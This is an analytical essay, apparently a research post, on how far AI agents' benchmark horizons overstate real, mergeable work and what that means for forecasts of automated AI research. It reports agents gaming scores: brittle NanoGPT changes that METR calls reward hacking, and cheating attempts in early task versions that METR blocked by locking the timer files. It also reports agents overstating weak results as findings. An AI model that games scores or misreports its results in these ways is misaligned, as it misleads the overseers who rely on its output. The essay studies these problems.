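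In July, METR (2026) introduced a different measure for longer work, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the idea came from METR's earlier tests, in which agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as budgets and difficulty grew.

METR tried the expenditure-horizon measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors need roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, to make training 1% faster. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

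These results suggest that agents' disadvantage grows with the size of the effort, but they are weak evidence of how often reviewers reject working code, because the contest scores training time. The contest's maintainer estimated that the project could in principle adopt about 70% of the models' ideas. In contrast, if each hour of work carried a 10% chance of a blocking fault, only 19% of 16-hour contributions would be acceptable. The comparison is loose, because human contributors spend most of those hours on ideas that fail, and the final change may be small. Still, it suggests that faults depend more on how much an agent has to build than on how long a person would take.

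### OpenAI's record of delegated research tasks

Companies can observe agents on real assignments instead of benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives success rates for research tasks that its staff delegated to coding agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate of success without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

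Both the successes and the human times are estimates. OpenAI explained its approach in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would take. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and the chart of success rates omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam writes that OpenAI updated this method for the November figures.

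In the September report, OpenAI also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. This supports the claim that longer tasks are further from being acceptable without help. It does not show that the final code was worse, since the person may have corrected the agent early on.

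Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. The table combines OpenAI's figures with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and TechRadar says their figures cover August to October. The other rows are specific tasks.

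| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the year, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement. At the rates in the table, shifting 43% of the delegated work from serving code to monitoring would raise the average by 23 points, as much as the measured gain on two-to-four-hour tasks. A shift that large is unlikely, but OpenAI's September report named technical help and monitoring, the kinds of work agents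 do best, as two areas where agent use had grown notably.

The figures allow a rough test of the accumulating-fault model. If every failure came from a fixed hourly risk, doubling a task's length would square its success rate. October's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks would then imply 21% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, but the actual rate was 35%. March's 23% would imply 5%, but the actual rate was 13%. Success fell more slowly with length than the model predicts. A mixture of one-off and accumulating failures fits better. For October, it gives a 60% chance of avoiding one-off failures and a 91% chance of getting through each hour without an accumulating one. For March, the figures are 41% and 82%. With two unknowns, however, the mixture can always fit two success rates, so the fit doesn't prove that it is right.

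These failures also include code that doesn't work at all, while the dispute over test-based scoring is about working code that a maintainer would reject. OpenAI's success rates may even include some working code that a maintainer would reject, as TechRadar reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to fix. Without test results for the same tasks, the figures can't show what share of passing work was acceptable at each task length.

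### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, uses these records to argue that the gap is widening. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real work with the lengths that benchmark trends predict. Two months earlier, he had given a skeptic's view of AI systems improving themselves in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026).

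He estimates that the real 80% horizon is 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data imply because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

Naam's benchmark figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles about every five ECI points. Naam extrapolates from this rule to estimate horizons for newer models. His estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real horizons.

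The extrapolation explains only a small part of these differences. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested directly. Even if no later model had improved on that, the benchmark horizon would still be 15 times OpenAI's real horizon and 27 times Google's.

Who was timed could explain much more of the difference. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on four short issues. If AI companies' specialists were faster than contractors by the same factors, the remaining difference would be twofold to sevenfold at OpenAI and twofold to eightfold at Google. Naam acknowledges this problem but puts the gap in speed at up to tenfold. Unclear instructions, messier surroundings, stricter standards of success and any leniency in the tests would together have to account for the rest.

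A large gap at one date could reflect a constant discount. Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, so his case for slower progress depends on the trend. He finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolation, and more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined very rapid automation of AI research. Google's figures cannot confirm the trend because they cover only one period.

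Four months is also a short time to measure growth over. The best ECI score rises by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, and by 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. At five points per doubling, the extrapolated horizon doubles about every four months. Naam's conclusion therefore depends on distinguishing roughly one doubling from a smaller increase over that period.

The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. The OpenAI rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks are enough to draw a curve like METR's if we treat the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

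| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At an 80% success rate, the horizon grows very slowly, as Naam says. At 50%, it grows almost as fast as the horizon on METR's chart, which has doubled about every four months since 2023. The two results differ because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the success curve. If METR's shared slope of 0.58 is used for both months, the doubling time is three to four months at either success rate. All these figures are rough, and the 80% horizons are the least reliable because they lie far below two hours, the shortest length in the data used here. OpenAI's November figures therefore support slower doubling at high reliability, but not clearly at the 50% rate that METR uses for its headline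 figure.

Mistakes in the estimated task lengths could also make the 80% horizon too short. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks that really take 15 minutes and 50% of those that really take two hours. On the kind of curve METR uses, its 80% horizon is 32 minutes. If a quarter of the tasks the classifier labels as 15 minutes really take two hours, the success rate on tasks with that label drops to 80%, and the measured horizon is only 15 minutes. Random errors flatten the curve even when the estimates are right on average.

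A steady error of this kind would not slow the trend much, but the errors may change as people learn what agents can do. Researchers may give a better agent less detailed instructions, or problems they would once have kept for themselves, and either habit would hide progress. If they learn to avoid tasks that usually fail, the records will exaggerate progress. OpenAI has warned that changes in what its staff delegate may have affected the success rates, and outsiders cannot check the classifier against the original sessions.

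Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* discusses the main chart from Naam's essay while answering a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's trend and similar metrics.

Other evidence from November points toward faster progress, though it was not a response to Naam. METR examined AI development at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* treats the findings as strong evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development.

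If that is right, agents have become much more useful in real research, even if they rarely reach 80% success on long tasks. But METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. And because METR measured the speedup on benchmarks, it could occur even as the gap between benchmarks and messier work widens.

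### A study with tasks from minutes to days

A blind study like the one needed to calibrate merge rates could also settle this question if the same models attempted tasks of about 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours and 40 hours from the same group of projects. It would need human attempts at every length, because maintainers may reject more of people's work on long tasks too.

Including the longest tasks would let the study detect a growing gap with fewer changes. If each hour of work had a 10% chance of introducing a blocking fault, maintainers would accept 90% of one-hour changes and 43% of eight-hour ones. The study would then need about 15 independent passing changes at each length for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the hourly risk were only 2%, the acceptance rates would be 98% and 85%, and the study would need about 72 changes at each length. At the same 2% risk,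 maintainers would accept 45% of 40-hour changes, so comparing those with one-hour changes would take only about ten of each.

Getting ten passing changes on 40-hour tasks would be expensive. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.58 would pass the tests on about 27% of attempts, so it would need nearly 40 attempts. Timing one person on one such task would also cost $4,000 at $100 an hour. Existing benchmarks have often had too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of METR's one-to-two-hour tasks but on none of those between two and four hours, a range with only six samples.

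Testing whether the acceptable horizon doubles more slowly than the test-based one would require models from at least two generations, preferably released a year or more apart. If test-based horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. The acceptable horizon would also grow eightfold under a constant discount, but only 2.8-fold if it doubled every eight months. The maintainers should review the old and new models' work during the same period. METR warns that open-source projects may change their standards as agents write more of their code. If the reviews took place years apart, that shift could look like a change in the models.

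The maintainers should also list every blocking fault and record how long it takes to repair. In August 2025, METR estimated that the four changes that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the developers' original time. A 12-hour task would also need about 26 minutes of repair if most of that time went to faults that occur once per task, but about four hours if faults increase in proportion to task length.

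## Whether code quality matters for automating AI research

The maintainers in METR's blind review look after libraries that many other programs depend on, so they reject code that will be hard to understand or change later. Much AI research code has one user and lasts a few days. If agents can do research without meeting a library maintainer's standard, the gap between test scores and acceptance rates matters less for automated AI research than for automated software engineering.

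### Throwaway experiments and shared systems

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new learning-rate schedule (a plan for how strongly each training step changes the model) makes a small model train faster. She needs a script that makes the comparison correctly. If the schedule doesn't help, she deletes the script, so its clumsy names and missing documentation don't matter. If the schedule does help, her team can keep the idea and rewrite the code.

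Her experiment also partly tests itself, unlike a fix to a plotting library. If the model reaches the same accuracy in less time, the schedule works, even if the script is messy. Agents may not need tidy code either. Short functions and explanatory comments mostly help people who have forgotten the code or never saw it, and an agent can reread thousands of lines in a few minutes.

These are good reasons to overlook formatting and documentation in exploratory work, but not errors that change the result. For example, an agent might accidentally copy test questions into the training data. The run would finish normally and the score would go up. Running it again would repeat the error and give the same high score.

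Silent bugs do the most damage when good ideas are rare. Suppose a company tries 100 ideas, five of which help, and bugs make one in 20 of the useless ideas look helpful. About ten ideas will appear to work, and half of those will be useless. If cheap agents let the company try 1,000 ideas, ten of which help, about five in six of the ideas that appear to work will be useless.

AI companies also have long-lived code, such as the large systems their researchers share to train models across thousands of chips and serve the finished models to users. A fault in these systems can waste an expensive training run or distort many experiments at once. OpenAI's agents succeeded far less often at writing serving code than at monitoring training runs.

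Poor code in a shared system slows down everyone who changes it later, including agents, which have more to read and may fix one copy of a duplicated function but miss the others. If poor code slowed work by a further 3% each month, a team whose speed AI had doubled would be back at its old speed in about two years. But later models might clean up earlier models' poor code, and the effort needed for repairs could fall faster than the poor code accumulates.

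### A maintainer's verdict on research code

METR's NanoGPT study includes a maintainer's judgment of AI-written research code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest, a program has to train a small language model on eight specified chips until its prediction error on unseen text falls to a fixed level. Contributors have cut the time this takes from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR's agents started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. METR then asked the contest's maintainer to review the ten main changes by the two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

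| Verdict | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mergeable, a good optimization | 3 | Loading the training data more efficiently |
| Mergeable, but less general | 4 | Having the model look back over less text late in training |
| Rejected as brittle | 2 | Freezing part of the network just before the finish |
| Rejected for having no impact | 1 | Fixing an occasional out-of-memory crash |

The maintainer would have merged seven of the ten, which matches the overall estimate of about 70%. None of the listed objections concerned documentation, formatting or readability. The two brittle changes got the model to the target sooner, but METR and the maintainer thought they fitted that exact target too closely. METR regards them as a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques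 were reasonable, however.

Those two changes supplied much of the speedup. METR estimates that without them, about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's was mergeable, leaving improvements of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. At METR's rate of $2,500 for each 1%, these improvements were worth about $2,250 and $1,250 of human labor, though each run could cost up to $10,000. The maintainer also described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings, which would be less useful for other models.

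The $2,500 rate is uncertain. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records together took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model that read all the contributions estimated 10 hours for each 1%. But it had underestimated the time for those six records, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. The finished code often showed little of the time spent on failed ideas. One small patch took 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the language model estimated seven.

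An agent's expenditure horizon depends heavily on this rate.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's range of zero to $3,300 for the six models therefore holds only at the middle rate. The agents may also have spent more than they needed to, because they had constant access to 32 chips and experiments made up 70 to 90% of most runs' costs. METR expects a more efficient setup to cut costs without changing the horizons dramatically. The Decoder points out that the six models do not include newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

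The study also shows that making a training result a reliable check can take a lot of work. METR reran the agents' programs at least 40 times for each claimed improvement to separate real gains from noise. Agents tried to cheat in early versions of the task, so METR moved the timer and the final measurement into files the agents couldn't edit. A researcher running a quick experiment is unlikely to take all these precautions.

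### Good engineering and rejected papers

The NanoGPT contest gives agents a number to improve, but much research starts with an open question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional computing credits. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

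The agents did all the engineering. They debugged crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. One agent found a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its main result, so agents can catch some silent bugs themselves. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The code could reproduce every result but sprawled across many folders, which Kirgis and colleagues say is common in academic research too.

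The graders rejected both papers, giving them two points and one point out of six. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the original authors', but tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. One agent tried a few ways to detect the change in the data and, when these failed, concluded that nothing of that kind could work, which one grader called "a huge leap".

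Both agents left more than half of their running budgets unspent, so they had the money to do better. An AI reviewer working from the finished papers also warned them about many of the same faults the graders found, and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

The agents' main weakness was judgment about which experiments to run and when to start over, so cleaner code would not have fixed either paper. Neither unit tests nor a maintainer's review would measure that judgment. METR's staff found a similar weakness when they judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

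Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex tool produced similar failures, so the cause probably wasn't just one model or its tools. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of that work is improving well-defined scores, the speedrun is a better guide to how soon AI could automate it.

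### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, the multiple had been 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. He uses a standard economic formula to estimate how much more research this represents:

U = M^β

Here U is the factor by which a researcher's total output grows, M is the factor by which their code output grows, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is 2.83. If coding took only a third of their time, U would be 2. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code.

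Kwa argues that researchers would have had little reason to produce so much code if it would be wasted because they still had to think and plan at their old speed. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, and each had originally taken half of researchers' time, even unlimited coding speed could only double the amount of code. He tried a range of assumptions about how well one kind of work can replace the other, and U mostly stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. When he assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, U fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

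This argument assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that each new line of code is as useful as an old one. There are reasons to doubt both. Developers in METR's first trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Those who worked on issues both with and without AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per issue when they could use it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is padded to the same extent, the real increase is 4.4-fold instead of eightfold, and Kwa's estimate for U drops to between 1.84 and 2.08.

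Kwa doubts that padding explains more than about half of the increase. AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and as far as he can tell, newer models don't write much wordier code. This is a reasonable argument about code length, but researchers may also be writing programs that nobody needs. At METR, Kwa has seen people use AI to build tools they would never have written by hand, such as a program that charts how a project's tasks depend on each other.

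His colleague Nate Rush thinks a doubling is plausible but that Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush argues that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. With that increase, Kwa's formula gives about 1.6.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, included a guess that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader replied that the quality of merged code would have to fall a lot for that to be true, and that good companies hold developers responsible for what they merge. Anthropic's line counts don't show whether quality fell. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a much smaller share of changes as output grew, and Kwa notes that very fast coding could leave researchers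 no time to read what they merge.

Even a true doubling of researchers' output would not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research and development is proportional to labor raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 makes research and development 1.77 times as fast, and multiplying it by 1.6 makes it 1.3 times as fast. This is one reason Anthropic could truthfully report in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

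### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has since tried to measure the pace more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data. According to extracts from METR's report that Zvi reproduces, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, staff surveys and counts of merged code, and conducted about 15 interviews.

METR's main public result is that growth on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate was 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's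 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions.

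Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he writes that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but thinks it is hard to say exactly how much.

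The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a speedup of only 1.4 from the public scores, after allowing for Claude Mythos's much larger training run, which usually produces a one-time jump in ability. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez considers this a fair point about the scores but relays a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, that METR relied more on the redacted evidence. The speedup also looks smaller when Mythos is compared with other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up. It seems fairly clear that there was a speedup, but the public evidence does not establish a doubling.

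Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls in October, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains. METR (2026) had already found an earlier staff survey unconvincing when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May. It also faulted the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

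### Faster research with code that still needs people

METR's interviewees described that kind of acceleration, with agents mostly assisting researchers rather than contributing on their own. An assistant can be useful even if most of its work is unacceptable. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each attempt independently has a one-in-five chance of producing something useful, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. The researcher can discard the failed attempts without a maintainer having to read them.

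But someone has to recognize the good attempt, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at acting on criticism of their own work. Suppose that choosing, checking and repairing agents' work takes a fifth of the time a project used to take. Research can then be at most five times as fast, even if the agents do everything else instantly. For research to go twice as fast, the rest of the work can take up to 30% of the original time. Poor code therefore does not prevent a twofold speedup, but it matters more as companies try to remove people from the process.

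People may also want readable code for safety reasons. Rodriguez worries that each faster generation of models leaves less time to verify that the next one is safe. An agent may be able to work with code that no person can follow, but its developers would then have to rely on other agents to explain how the training system works.

METR's 1.9 figure cannot show whether any of this is happening, because the index measures performance on tasks that are easy to check. A constant overstatement would not affect the growth rates, but if the overstatement has grown since October 2025, some of the measured acceleration is not real. For example, if the index used to rise by ten points a year and now rises by 19, but four of those 19 points come from models getting better at passing tests without doing better work, the true acceleration would be 1.5 times.

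The index can also miss real progress. Rodriguez reports that METR observed that AI models' scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been improving much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A finished model's scores also don't directly measure the quality of the code that trained it. If agents are making Anthropic's training systems harder to maintain, the effect might appear only later, as slower progress on future models.

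## How forecasters correct for the gap

Many forecasts of automated software work predict when AI will reach a milestone that the AI Futures Project calls the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An agent that passes tests but leaves people to repair its code would not qualify. A forecaster who starts from METR's horizons therefore has to account for code that passes the tests but that a maintainer would reject.

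### What a discount does to a date

A simple extrapolation needs today's horizon H, the horizon R that an automated coder would require, and the doubling time D. The time left is

T = D × log₂(R / H)

Suppose a maintainer's standard shortens every model's horizon by the same factor k. The useful horizon is then H/k, and the time left becomes

T = D × log₂(kR / H) = D × log₂(R / H) + D × log₂(k)

Discounting horizons by a constant factor k delays the forecast date by D × log₂(k), where D is the doubling time, whatever the current and required horizons are. If horizons double every four months, a twofold discount delays the date by four months and a hundredfold discount by about 27.

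The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's TH1.1 suite can measure reliably, and ends at 2,000 hours, about one working year. The sevenfold discount is METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on short fixes.

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No discount, doubling every 4 months | 7.0 | 28 months |
| Sevenfold discount, doubling every 4 months | 9.8 | 39 months |
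| No discount, doubling every 6 months | 7.0 | 42 months |
| Sevenfold discount, doubling every 6 months | 9.8 | 59 months |

The discount alone adds 11 months, and the slower doubling alone adds 14. Together they add 31, because the extra doublings the discount requires also take longer. The slower doubling matters even more for higher targets, since each further doubling adds another two months.

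If test-based horizons keep doubling every four months and useful ones every six, the gap between them would double every year and reach about 200-fold after 59 months. Agents would then pass the tests on projects of 200 working years, while maintainers would accept only half of their one-year projects. That is hard to picture, so the growth rates may not stay so far apart for five years.

A forecaster can also build the discount into R. If a company needs acceptable work on month-long (167-hour) tasks, and test-only scoring inflates horizons sevenfold, the required benchmark horizon is 1,169 hours. Raising R this way gives the same forecast date as dividing today's horizon by seven, so doing both would count the correction twice.

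### Benchmarks and gaps

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines an AI company going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland recalls in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

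A supplement to the scenario predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, a milestone similar to the automated coder but somewhat more demanding. One of its methods, called benchmarks and gaps, started from the date when agents were expected to match the best human experts on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems that METR also uses. The forecasters then estimated how long agents would need to close each gap between that benchmark and the real job, including longer projects, much larger codebases, and work without unit tests or other ready-made feedback. Their simulation shortened these periods according to how much they expected AI to speed up its own development.

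The step for missing feedback comes closest to accounting for unmergeable code, because an agent without tests has to judge for itself when its work is good enough. But the forecasters had to guess its length, and METR published its first review of mergeability four months later. Adding time in this way has the same effect as dividing the horizon by a constant. If the horizon doubles every four months, adding a six-month step is equivalent to dividing it by 2.8.

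Lifland also adjusted the model's output by hand, from December 2028 to 2030 for his own median, because he suspected that the model had left things out. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

### The required horizon

The AI Futures Project then built the AI Futures Model, which measures progress in effective compute, a combination of the computing power that goes into an AI and the efficiency of its algorithms. The original version used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. Each forecaster chose the horizon such a coder would need at 80% success, rather than METR's usual 50%.

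AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2 April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the task horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

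The formula shows roughly how much each change mattered. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026, so a requirement of three working years was about 12.4 doublings away. Cutting the doubling time brings the forecast forward by about 19 months, and lowering the requirement to one year brings it forward by another six. A plain extrapolation with the new values reaches the requirement in late 2029. Kokotajlo's median is more than a year earlier, which is possible because the full model allows growth to speed up.

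In this version, any allowance for unmergeable code has to be part of the required horizon. Few engineers do single tasks that take a year, so the requirement leaves room for a large discount. If an automated coder only needed to do acceptable work on month-long tasks, a one-year requirement would contain a twelvefold discount. Kokotajlo gave no such breakdown in April, so his cut from three years to one could mean that he now expected a smaller gap, or that he thought agents could replace engineers without handling such large projects.

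### Speedups and revenue instead of horizons

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought relying on horizons had "huge weaknesses" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It is unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and forecasters disagree strongly about how much horizon growth will accelerate. The three forecasters added two alternatives to horizons: how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, and how much revenue the leading company earns.

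They prefer the first. In its simplest form, the method takes the speedup u and assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for an automated coder. The time left is therefore

T = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

The table shows how the date changes with each estimate, counting from August 2026.

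| Speedup now | Doubling time of u − 1 | Speedup needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The speedup of 32 is the median the full model implies for an automated coder. The 1.04 figure comes from the new developers in METR's second productivity trial, and Kokotajlo treats it as something like a lower bound. The date depends much less on the final speedup than on today's speedup and its growth.

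A speedup needs no separate discount for unmergeable code, because time spent repairing or discarding an agent's work already reduces it. In principle, this makes it a better basis for the forecast than a horizon. But the AI Futures Project relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, implying a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. The two survey figures are also not quite comparable, because the earlier one is a median for a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean.

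If staff always exaggerate u − 1 by the same factor, the doubling time of u − 1 stays correct and the forecast date for the automated coder moves by a fixed amount. For example, if the true speedup were 1.5 instead of 2, the date would be one doubling, or five months, later. If the exaggeration grew over time, the doubling time would look too short, just as it would in METR's trend if the gap grew.

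One reader of the August post argued that AI could make engineers many times faster and still be useless without them, so evidence of agents working independently should count for much more. This is a fair objection to choosing a 20-fold speedup, or any other, as the point where a company could do without engineers.

Revenue is a looser way to account for unmergeable code, since customers have little reason to keep paying for work they can't use. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

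The horizon, speedup and revenue methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, although Lifland saw the simple speedup model's output before setting some of his. The same three people made the estimates for every method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

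Brendan Halstead, the third author, considered the model overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also suggested that agents' judgment and alignment might limit coding automation more than their technical skill does. Shortcomings in judgment and alignment already reduce the speedup. In this version of the growing-gap argument, growth in the speedup will slow if these abilities improve more slowly than technical skill.

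The group also checks how closely events follow its 2025 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures were progressing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The estimated speedup of AI research had fallen much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start. But they accept that AI is also helping researchers less than they had predicted.

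### The November forecasts

METR's report on Anthropic, released on 5 November, shortened these timelines far more than the August changes had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of such a large acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

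The update focuses on the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. A company has reached it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post of his reproduced in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

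| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, assuming the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extrapolated in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
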